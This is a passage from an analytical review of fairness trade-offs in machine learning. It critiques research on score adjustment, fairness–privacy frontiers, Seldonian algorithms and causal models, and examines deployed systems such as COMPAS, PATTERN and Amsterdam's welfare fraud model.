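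Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this worked because places were scarce. Near the top of a ranking, people just below the threshold are almost as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping some of them barely lowers precision. Likewise, in the running example with 300 places, equalising recall doesn't lower precision, because everyone chosen has a score of 0.8. With 700 places, it lowers precision from 80% to 68%, because many of the extra people chosen in group B have a score of 0.2. In Kansas, however, precision barely changed at any list size Rodolfa and colleagues tried.

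This is good evidence that one fairness criterion can be met with little loss of accuracy, and it comes from real agencies and later data rather than old benchmarks. But Rodolfa and colleagues required only equal recall. If base rates differ, equal recall still leaves a gap between the groups in precision or in false positive rates, and the experiments did not limit either.

They also found that a more elaborate method, choosing the best model separately for each racial group, can work poorly when a group is small. In Kansas, Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort, and the method left their recall further from that of other groups than a single model for everyone did. This is probably because a model chosen using data on few people looks more precise than it is, so the method reserves too few places for that group. When the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share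 above 20%, the method did about as well as the single model.

### Adjusting the scores of trained models

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, applied limits from all three families of criteria to trained models. They sorted scores into 50 bins and used an integer program that could move part of a group from one bin to a nearby one. The program was set up to minimize the total movement of scores while keeping three gaps between groups within preset limits: the gap in the share of each group in a bin (independence), in that share among people with the same outcome (separation), and in the outcome rate within a bin (sufficiency). Each limit applied to the bin with the largest gap.

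The choice of solver greatly affected the results. Hsu and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. On COMPAS, a standard solver that improves a solution step by step often failed to finish within ten minutes, and its results had an average AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. The integer program reached 0.74 under the same limits. A builder who tried only the standard solver might have concluded that the specification could not be met.

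In a further experiment, Hsu and colleagues aimed to halve all three gaps on US census data, and measured the result on people whom the program had not seen. These are averages over 20 random splits of the data, with gaps in percentage points:

| Task | AUC | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.891 → 0.890 | 1.7 → 1.3 | 3.6 → 2.3 | 19.9 → 15.1 |
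| Poverty | 0.832 → 0.832 | 2.5 → 1.5 | 4.0 → 2.3 | 13.1 → 11.7 |
| Travel time | 0.744 → 0.744 | 3.1 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 2.7 | 17.4 → 14.8 |
| Moving home | 0.741 → 0.741 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 17.4 |
| Health insurance | 0.718 → 0.718 | 6.0 → 3.2 | 6.8 → 5.8 | 37.3 → 20.5 |
| Public coverage | 0.793 → 0.792 | 3.0 → 2.0 | 4.0 → 2.4 | 15.9 → 14.4 |

All three gaps shrank in every task, and the AUC fell by less than 0.001. Hsu and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions can be negligible, but the remaining gaps don't support that. Every gap shrank by less than half, and in the worst bin the groups' outcome rates still differed by 12 to 21 points, depending on the task. Some of this difference is probably sampling error, since the worst of 50 bins may contain few people from one of the groups.

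The small numbers for independence are also misleading. With 50 bins, the average bin holds 2% of a group, so a gap of 1.3 points is large. If the gap favored the same group in each of the top 25 bins, a threshold at the middle bin could flag the two groups at rates more than 30 points apart.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets the builder choose a compromise between calibration and the two balance conditions. The method uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while keeping the total squared distance that scores move as small as possible. For each group, it computes three target distributions, one for each criterion. For calibration, it replaces each score with the observed outcome rate at that score. For balance in the negative class, it moves the scores of people without the outcome towards a distribution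 common to both groups, and it does the same in the positive class for people with the outcome.

The builder then gives each target a weight, and the method finds the distribution with the smallest weighted squared distance to all three. For small loans, Zehlike and colleagues suggest weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among people who would default.

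They tested the method on 62,461 articles of women's clothing from the online shop Zalando. The two groups were brands that customers saw often and brands that they rarely saw, and an article counted as relevant if enough of the customers who saw it clicked on it. The original ranking model missed 76% of the relevant articles from prominent brands and 99% of those from obscure ones. Different weights changed the gaps between the groups as follows:

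| Weights | Gap in FPR (points) | Gap in FNR (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 12.0 | 22.6 |
| Calibration only | 30.6 | 41.8 |
| Balance for the negative class only | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Balance for the positive class only | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Equal weights | 12.0 | 17.0 |

Calibrating the scores nearly doubled the FNR gap and more than doubled the FPR gap. This conflict is consistent with Elzayn and Goldin's finding that reducing one kind of violation tends to increase the other. Equal weights gave a compromise, but no setting brought either gap below 7 points. Zehlike and colleagues report error rates and accuracy but not the remaining miscalibration, so their results don't show how much calibration was lost in the compromise.

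They also ran the method on invented credit data, in which the original scores greatly exaggerated a true difference between two groups. Equal weights raised accuracy from 85% to 88% and narrowed the FPR gap from 87 points to 50. With all the weight on balance for the negative class, the gap was still 38 points. If the method had given people without the outcome the same distribution of scores in both groups, the FPRs would have been equal at any threshold, so the remaining gap shows that it fell well short of that criterion in this test.

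On COMPAS, the method changed almost no decisions. Zehlike and colleagues counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk, and in their comparison of men and women, only people who scored exactly 5 changed category. With all the weight on calibration, the women among them became low risk and the men stayed high risk. With equal weights, both the men and the women became low risk, which is the same as raising the cutoff to 6. Only 47% of the people who scored 5 had reoffended, and Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning the model rather than adjusting it.

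## Experiments that set fairness, privacy, robustness and accuracy together

When every target is a fairness criterion, a builder can often adjust the scores or decisions of a finished model and check all the criteria on the same table of groups, scores and outcomes. Privacy and robustness depend on how the builder trains the model, so each new combination of targets may need a new model. To find which combinations are feasible, experimenters train many models with different settings, record each model's results, and keep the models on the Pareto frontier.

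### A frontier for fairness and privacy

In *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a regulator who sets limits on models much as environmental agencies set limits on emissions. One limit, γ, caps the demographic parity gap, defined here as the difference between how often the model gives a label to one group and how often it gives that label to everyone else. The other limit is the privacy budget, ε. Builders will pursue accuracy anyway, so the regulator mainly needs to know which pairs of limits are attainable and how much accuracy is lost under each pair.

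FairPATE, the paper's main algorithm, extends PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). The builder splits the private data into, say, 100 parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public images, and a "student" model learns from those labels. The builder releases only the student. One person's record can affect only one teacher, and so only one vote per image. Random noise added to the vote counts hides that vote's effect.

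FairPATE handles each public image as follows:

1. It adds noise to the vote count of the leading label. If the result is below a threshold, the image gets no label, because a close vote reveals more about individual teachers.
2. Otherwise it adds fresh noise to all the counts and picks the label with the highest total.
3. If the person's group has had too few labels so far for a reliable estimate of its rates, the image gets the label.
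4. Once there are enough, FairPATE calculates what the group's gap would be with this label included. The image gets the label only if the gap stays below γ.

The student runs a similar fairness check during use, so it leaves some queries unanswered. The check causes no further privacy loss because it uses labels that already contain noise. FairPATE also uses approximate differential privacy, which Agarwal's impossibility theorem doesn't cover.

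The point at which the builder enforces fairness makes a difference. Suppose the builder instead balances the private data before training, by removing records from the larger group. Adding one person can then change which other records stay, so the privacy guarantee weakens. For two groups, Yaghini and colleagues prove that a method with budget ε then has a guarantee of only Kε, where

K = 2 + ⌈2γ/(1 − γ)⌉

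and the brackets mean rounding up. At γ = 0.05, K is 3, so a promised ε of 1 becomes 3.

Another option is to have the teachers label the images, then discard some labels to make the student's training data fair. Yaghini and colleagues argue that this wastes privacy budget on labels the student never sees. On a dataset of coloured digits, with a gap of 0.01 and the same ε, this approach was 80.9% accurate, compared with 85.6% for FairPATE. But it answered more queries, 69% compared with 62%.

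The frontier is clearest on UTKFace, a set of about 23,700 photos of faces, where the model predicts gender and the groups are defined by race. With ε = 3, the model can answer 84% of queries if the gap is limited to 0.05. Raising the limit to 0.1 increases this to 89% and improves accuracy by 1.5%, with the same privacy guarantee.

Yaghini and colleagues also tested FairDP-SGD, which adds noise during training and penalises the demographic parity gap. The next table compares the two algorithms on UTKFace when the builder prioritises one property. The last column shows accuracy multiplied by the share of queries answered.

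| Priority | Algorithm | ε | Largest gap | Accuracy | Queries answered | Correct answers, share of all queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | FairPATE | 8.65 | 0.01 | 83.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Fairness | FairDP-SGD | 8 | 0.01 | 81.2% | 72% | 58% |
| Privacy | FairPATE | 2 | 0.13 | 74.0% | 98% | 73% |
| Privacy | FairDP-SGD | 2 | 0.15 | 75.3% | 99% | 75% |
| Accuracy | FairPATE | 10 | 0.2 | 82.9% | 97% | 80% |
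| Accuracy | FairDP-SGD | 10 | 0.1 | 81.3% | 96% | 78% |

FairPATE's fairest model appears more accurate than its most accurate model only because the accuracy figure excludes the queries that the fairest model refused to answer. The privacy guarantee is also weak, since at ε = 8.65 one person's record can change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 5,700.

The running example shows how refusals can hide the accuracy lost by meeting a fairness target. The plain threshold flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Suppose a filter refuses to decide about 264 of the flagged people in A and 264 of the unflagged people in B. Among the people who remain, the groups' flagging rates are within 5 percentage points of each other and accuracy is still 80%. Without refusals, exact demographic parity would lower accuracy to 71%. But the filter leaves 528 of the 2,000 people without a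 decision, and a court would still have to decide about them. Whether refusals are acceptable depends on what happens to these people, and the overall share of queries answered doesn't show which groups they come from.

The measured frontier also depends on the algorithms that produced it. On the coloured digits, with ε = 1 and a gap of 0.1, FairPATE reached 73.8% accuracy and FairDP-SGD reached 88.8%, and both answered every query. A regulator who had seen only FairPATE's results would have overestimated the accuracy lost to those limits by 15 points.

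A similar dataset can help regulators who don't have access to the builder's private data. The frontiers for UTKFace and FairFace, two sets of face photos, had very similar shapes, although accuracy differed. In both, the model predicted gender and the groups were defined by race. Datasets with other tasks gave different shapes, so a regulator couldn't apply limits from face photos to chest X-rays, for example.

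### Regulators, builders and fines

Knowing the frontier doesn't give the builder a reason to stay within the limits. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulate a repeated game between a builder, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator. The builder wants the lowest error rate. Each regulator wants its own limit met, and can impose a fine proportional to the excess. The builder therefore minimises

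error + λ_fair × C_fair × (excess gap) + λ_priv × C_priv × (excess ε).

The regulators choose the two fine rates, C_fair and C_priv. Only the builder knows λ_fair and λ_priv, which convert the fines into equivalent amounts of error. Yaghini and colleagues estimated them at 0.3 and 0.01 for the face datasets. With C_fair = 3, the fine for exceeding the gap limit by 5 points is equivalent to 4.5 points of error. With C_priv = 1.5, the fine for each unit of ε above the limit is equivalent to 1.5 points of error, so the builder gains from exceeding the privacy limit only if accuracy improves by more than 1.5 points per unit.

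In the simulation, all players start from a frontier calculated in advance. They take turns adjusting the limits, the fines or the model. After each round, the simulation trains a new model at the chosen levels and updates the frontier, since estimates between measured points can be wrong.

When the regulators announced limits but no fines, the builder first met the limits and then moved away from them to gain accuracy. All four games ended with a violation of the fairness limit or the privacy limit. The limits were attainable, since the first models met them. In another game, the regulators had only FairFace and the builder had UTKFace. The builder's models were about 2% more accurate than the regulators' own, but the privacy and fairness outcomes were similar, and the builder generally kept to the limits.

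Large enough fines stopped the violations. With the fairness and privacy rates both at 1, many games exceeded the fairness limit by about 6 points. Raising both rates to 3 eliminated the fairness violations but led to larger privacy violations, which stopped only when the regulators raised the privacy rate to 4.5. As with the unfairness budget, reducing violations of one target increased violations of another. Very high fines can also drive builders out of the market.

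The results also depended on who moved first. When the builder did, its models' accuracy and the share of queries they answered were both 5 points higher than when the regulators did. The fairness gap was only 0.02 larger, but the privacy parameter ε was higher by 4, which multiplies the permitted change in probabilities by about 55. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should announce their limits first.

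These results come from simulated players with simple motives, while a real builder also cares about costs, reputation and competitors. The fines also depend on the regulator being able to measure a violation, which is much harder for privacy than for fairness. An auditor can estimate a fairness gap from a model's answers, but cannot reliably work out the privacy parameter ε without knowing how the builder trained the model.

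### Algorithms that refuse to return an unsafe model

A frontier shows what models have achieved, but a builder with a fixed specification may prefer an algorithm that takes the limits as input and returns only a model that meets them. Thomas et al. (2019) proposed a general design for such algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, calling them Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines one or more undesirable behaviours and sets a maximum probability for each. The algorithm's designer, not the user, is responsible for ensuring that the guarantee holds.

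A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to meet the limits. Then it tests the candidate on the other part. If the test shows with enough confidence that the candidate meets every limit, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

One application was predicting students' grades, which a university might use to filter applicants. An overview from the University of Massachusetts reports that three standard algorithms, trained on data from 43,303 students, had different average errors for men and women. A user could require a Seldonian algorithm to keep this difference below a chosen limit with, say, 95% confidence.

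Many models have settings that a builder can change after training, and the builder must find one that meets every limit. If the builder tests thousands of settings on the same data, some unsuitable ones will pass by luck. The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. With 6,480 settings and a permitted 10% chance of any false pass, an unsuitable setting could pass its test at most once in about 65,000 tries, and many good settings would fail a test that strict.

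Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*. Their method uses one part of the data to find the settings on the Pareto frontier and rank them by how likely they are to meet all the limits. It then tests them in that order on fresh data and stops at the first failure. A setting must pass for every limit, so its weakest result determines whether it passes. Each test can use the full 10% allowance because the method can approve an unsuitable setting only if the first unsuitable one in the ranking passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

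The builder can pick the approved setting that does best on a measure that has no limit, such as the amount of computation. If the first setting fails, the method abstains.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto Testing to speed up BERT, a language model, on five text classification tasks. The settings determined how many words, layers and other components the model could skip. On one task, choosing settings without the final test broke the accuracy limit more than the permitted 10% of the time, while the methods with guarantees stayed within it. Of these methods, Pareto Testing needed the least computation across all the tasks. In another experiment, it limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst-affected class of text. The limit on the average determined the result when it was strict, but once it was loosened, the limit on the worst class determined the result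 instead.

These experiments are good evidence that the guarantee works for accuracy and cost, but they didn't test fairness between groups of people or privacy. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) addresses a similar problem with user-defined limits on error, unfairness and computing cost. One of the settings it tunes is the weight of a fairness penalty during training. Privacy limits fit this approach less well, because a test on held-out people cannot establish the privacy parameter ε.

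### Why "no solution found" does not prove infeasibility

A Seldonian algorithm returns a model only when the data provide strong evidence for it. If it returns nothing, there may be no suitable model, or the evidence may have been too weak.

The earlier lottery that flags 270 people in group A has false positive rates that differ by 4.9 points between groups, so it meets a limit of 5 points. If an algorithm tested this rule on another 2,000 people with the same make-up, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points, the algorithm would need to measure a gap below about 2.3 points, which would happen only about one time in 18. For the rule to have an even chance of passing, the test would need over two million people.

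Stricter guarantees make this worse. The calculation above assumes that the measured gap is approximately normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that is valid for any distribution, but with 2,000 people it cannot certify a gap smaller than about 11 points, even if the measured gap is zero. An algorithm that relied on it would reject even a rule that flags nobody, which has no false positives in either group. It would return "no solution found" every time, although that rule meets the specification.

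An earlier paper on the approach, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), acknowledges that strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need impractical amounts of data. It favours "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use approximations such as the normal distribution. These can return solutions from realistic amounts of data, but they keep the chance of undesirable behaviour only approximately below the limit.

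The search can also cause failure, as it can in ordinary training. For example, Pareto Testing can miss good settings because one unlucky failure at the top of the ranking ends the test.

A builder can find out more by repeating the search with more data, looser limits or a different type of model. If more data solves the problem, the specification was feasible all along. Proving a specification infeasible takes a different kind of argument, such as Chouldechova's identity or an exact calculation of what a score can reach.

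### Loosening the targets that cost most

Instead of returning nothing, an algorithm can change the targets. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) describe such a method in *Resilient Constrained Learning*. The builder supplies the original limits and a cost for loosening them. The algorithm then trains the model and chooses the limits at the same time, by minimising

prediction loss + cost of loosening.

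It loosens each limit until the penalty for loosening it slightly more would equal the resulting drop in prediction loss. The limits that most harm the model's predictions therefore loosen the most.

In the running example, suppose the original target is equal flagging rates, and each point of difference allowed between the groups' rates adds 0.3 points of accuracy. If the penalty for allowing a difference of u is 1.5u², it rises at a rate of 3u as the limit loosens. This rate matches the accuracy gain of 0.3 at u = 0.1, so the algorithm would allow a difference of 10 points, and accuracy would rise from 71% to 74%. The algorithm would loosen another limit by only one point if loosening it added a tenth as much accuracy. Doubling the penalty would halve both differences.

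The method also works when the original targets cannot all be met. Under Hounie and colleagues' assumptions, the gain from loosening the targets grows without limit as they get close to infeasible, so the method always settles on targets that can be met together. The builder then learns how far each target had to move, which is more useful than learning only that no solution was found. The theory requires a smooth trade-off in which each further loosening gains less than the one before, and it holds only approximately for neural networks.

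The hardest target to meet may also be the most important. If a hospital's model predicts poorly for a small group of patients, a limit on that group's error rate will be hard to meet, and the algorithm will loosen it more than the others. The builder can prevent this by setting a larger penalty for loosening that limit, but then has to decide in advance how much the group's errors matter. If the limit is set by law, the algorithm must not loosen it at all.

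Hounie and colleagues tested the method on image classification and on training across several organisations with different data, but not on fairness and privacy together. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), other researchers adapt the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer has to reduce the prediction loss by a set proportion from the layer before, and the method loosens this requirement where a layer cannot meet it.

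### Side effects between properties

These algorithms protect only the properties in the specification. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews what can happen to the others. It covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and for every pair it gives examples in which improving either property harms the other.

DP-SGD, a training method that protects privacy, can harm small groups by limiting how much the model learns from their records. In each step of ordinary training, every record shifts the model's parameters, and records that the model predicts badly shift them more. DP-SGD caps the size of each record's shift and then adds noise. If the cap is 1, a shift of 0.8 from a common group's record is unchanged, but a shift of 4 from a rare group's record is cut to 1. The rare group's record then has only 1.25 times as much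 influence as the common group's, down from five times as much, so the model learns less from the people it predicts worst.

Fairness methods can weaken privacy. They often give underrepresented people more weight in training, which can lead the model to memorise their records. An attacker can then more easily work out whether one of those people was in the training data (a membership inference attack). The evidence is mixed, since some fairness methods protect against standard versions of this attack but leave the model more exposed to versions that take group membership into account.

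The usual defence against tampered inputs is adversarial training, which means training the model on inputs altered to fool it. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and widen the differences in accuracy between classes. It can also expose training data. Cresswell reports that Song and colleagues tested six defences against tampering, and that all six made membership inference attacks more successful. Fairness methods, in turn, can move the boundary between yes and no closer to the training examples, so an attacker can reverse a decision with a smaller change to the input.

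Making a model's uncertainty estimates equally reliable across groups can still lead to unfair decisions. Some models return a list of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. If the list contains the right answer less often for one group, the builder can correct this by giving that group longer lists. But people make better decisions when the lists are short, so they may make more mistakes about that group than before.

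Cresswell deliberately looked for negative interactions and notes that positive ones exist too. The review is good evidence that side effects can occur in any combination of these properties, but it doesn't show how large they usually are. Mangold and colleagues' limit, for instance, implies that privacy noise has little effect on the fairness of a simple model with enough data. A builder has to measure the side effects in each case. Cresswell recommends checking every relevant property whenever a change is meant to improve one.

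### A causal model that did well on most properties

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) think many of these side effects are avoidable. Their position paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, describes each property as a requirement that something stay the same when something else changes. Fairness requires stable predictions when a person's group changes, privacy requires a stable model when one record changes, and robustness requires stable performance when the environment changes. Methods that enforce these requirements on all the data at once also remove useful information, but a builder who knows what causes what could remove only the harmful connections.

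Binkyte and colleagues tested the idea on 6,000 invented patients from three hospitals. The model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In the invented data, age affects readmission directly, through insurance type and through laboratory results. They consider the first two effects unfair and the third legitimate. Hospital policies also affect readmission. A measurement artefact differs between hospitals but has no effect on patients.

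The experiment compared five methods:

| Method | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | Uses age group, laboratory results, insurance type and the artefact |
| Privacy noise | Adds noise to all of those inputs |
| Fairness penalty | Leaves out age and penalises differences in average predictions between age groups |
| Partly causal | Leaves out age, varies insurance type artificially and trains on data from additional invented hospitals |
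| Fully causal | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital |

The fully causal model was best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partly causal model was best on robustness, which was measured on data from a hospital that was not in any model's training set. Each of the other three methods did well on only one or two properties.

Much of this result follows from how the experiment defines the properties. It measures explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital. Those are the fully causal model's only inputs, so it gets a perfect score automatically, as Binkyte and colleagues point out. The fairness measure has the same problem, because it records how much a prediction changes when insurance type changes, and the predictions of a model that doesn't use insurance type cannot change.

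Privacy depends on the same variable. The attacker sees a patient's laboratory results and the model's prediction, and tries to guess the insurance type. The fully causal prediction adds only information about the hospital, which is unrelated to insurance in the invented data, so it cannot help the attacker. The model has no differential privacy guarantee, and this test does not measure whether an attacker could find out who was in the training data. Binkyte and colleagues cite a result more relevant to that question from Tople and colleagues, who found that causal models need less noise for comparable protection.

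The lead in accuracy is harder to dismiss, but the comparison was uneven. Only the fully causal model received the hospital as a direct input, while the others could only infer it from the noisy artefact. With enough data, a standard model also given the hospital should be able to match the causal model's accuracy, because it could learn to ignore the other inputs. Binkyte and colleagues answer that the causal analysis led them to include the hospital. This reasonably defends the analysis, but it doesn't show that unfair connections can be removed without losing accuracy.

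Whether the fully causal model is fair also depends on the fairness criterion. Its predictions still differ between age groups because age affects laboratory results. Demographic parity would count this as unfair, and Zhao and Gordon's bound would apply. The causal approach avoids that conflict because the difference counts as legitimate under it, but whether the difference is legitimate is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the causal graph.

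The simulation supports the narrower claim that when one variable causes several problems, a builder who knows this can fix them together by removing it, as with insurance type. But the fully causal model received the true causal graph, which nobody has for real patients, and the experiment covered one simulated scenario with one set of effects. The partly causal method did well with less knowledge, so it may be more practical. A stronger test would give every method the same inputs, use real data, and measure how quickly the advantage disappears when the assumed graph is wrong.

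## What happened in deployed systems

Courts, welfare offices and police forces lack the known causes and correct records that come with invented patients. Their systems also have to work on people who were not in the training data.

### COMPAS in Broward County

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75%.

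COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more ("medium" or "high") as a flag, because the maker's guide says such scores get more attention from supervision agencies. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. These rates follow from the four cells that ProPublica published for each group:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
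| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False omission rate | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

Northpointe, whose products equivant now sells, rejected the accusation of bias. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* defends the score by citing predictive parity and "accuracy equity", which means that the score ranks people about equally well in each group.

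The dispute was over which rows of the table matter. ProPublica had itself reported both precision figures and found that the score put pairs of defendants in the right order about 62% of the time for both races.

COMPAS didn't fully meet Northpointe's criterion either. Black defendants were arrested again somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label, whether the label was "low" or not. Correcting this could have widened the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica had criticized. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. By Chouldechova's identity, it would have been about 2.2 times as high with exactly equal precision and unchanged false negative rates.

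A flag can be unreliable even when its precision is similar across groups. COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, with a precision of 21% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. So about four out of five flagged people in each group had no new arrest for a violent crime within two years.

The defence used for race did not hold for sex. Among people rated "high", 61.2% of men reoffended within two years but only 47.5% of women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

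### Disputes over the COMPAS data

Northpointe also objected to the samples. One of ProPublica's analyses used only people with two years of records, while another included people with shorter records and showed lower accuracy. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the second method takes time into account, so it could properly include those people.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more serious problem in the two-year data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of records unless they had been arrested again, so the data contained too many reoffenders.

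This mistake affects Northpointe's figures more than the reporters' own. Suppose a quarter of the reoffenders in each group should not have been in the data, and their scores were similar to those of the other reoffenders. Removing them would lower precision from 63% to 56% for black defendants and from 59% to 52% for white defendants. The error rates would stay the same, because the false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only from people who did.

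I put less weight on another of the reporters' findings, that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending.

The adjustment grouped ages into only three bands, although age was the strongest predictor of the score. Age differences within a band could therefore appear as an effect of race.

Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending, so uneven policing could have distorted every row of the table that depends on the outcome. The data don't show whether any judge detained someone because of a score, so the table measures errors in labels rather than harm to defendants.

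### Yearly reviews of a federal prison tool

The First Step Act of 2018 makes checks of this kind routine for US federal prisons. It led to PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of committing crimes after release, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*. The Justice Department has to review the tool every year and publish the results. For the fourth review, the National Institute of Justice hired two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque.

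The reviews cover accuracy, racial and ethnic neutrality, and "dynamic validity", which concerns changes in prisoners' scores over time. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. That looks better than the 62% to 66% of pairs that COMPAS ranked correctly in Broward County, though the populations and outcomes differ.

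If "neutrality" means only that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in every racial group, a tool can be neutral and still have very different error rates across those groups. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) adds information on individual items by race and ethnicity, which can help readers locate the source of a difference but not decide which difference matters most.

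### How Amsterdam chose a fairness target

Amsterdam chose its fairness measure before using its system on live cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find problems in a higher share of them, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and get better results than its caseworkers did.

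Much of what is known about Amsterdam's welfare fraud model comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story behind it. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not an applicant's sex, age or nationality. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations.

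The city decided to equalise the "false positive share", which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected equal precision because it thought that measure was too concerned with the model's efficiency. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
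| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the last one, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so the city's measure and the ordinary false positive rate can't both be equal across the two groups unless nobody is wrongly flagged. If 15% of each group were wrongly flagged, the city's target would be met exactly, but the false positive rate would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. An honest non-Dutch applicant would therefore face a higher risk of investigation than an honest Dutch one.

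### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on past applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who had roughly the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

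To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among applications that had not, it did the reverse. The reweighting nearly removed the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

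Other measures got worse. The gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong widened, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and non-parents. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

Lighthouse Reports considers the first of these side effects mathematically guaranteed. It argues that when true rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in flagging rates or in the share of wrong flags. The theorems imply only that some measure had to get worse, and it could have been the detection of errors. Suppose the city had cancelled a random 41% of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rates would then have been equal, the gap in flagging rates would have shrunk from 18 points to 3, and the share of wrong flags would not have changed in either group. But the model would have missed 65%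 of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, up from 41%.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council objected to imposing the burden at all, so equalising it between groups doesn't answer the objection.

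Amsterdam went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

Neither advantage held up in the pilot of nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

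The model probably produced the extra flags because its threshold was too low for real applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men were wrongly flagged, the rate for women would be 22% higher than for men, but the two-point difference would be only about 1.3 times its standard error. The same ratio would be stronger evidence of a real difference if wrong flags were more common.

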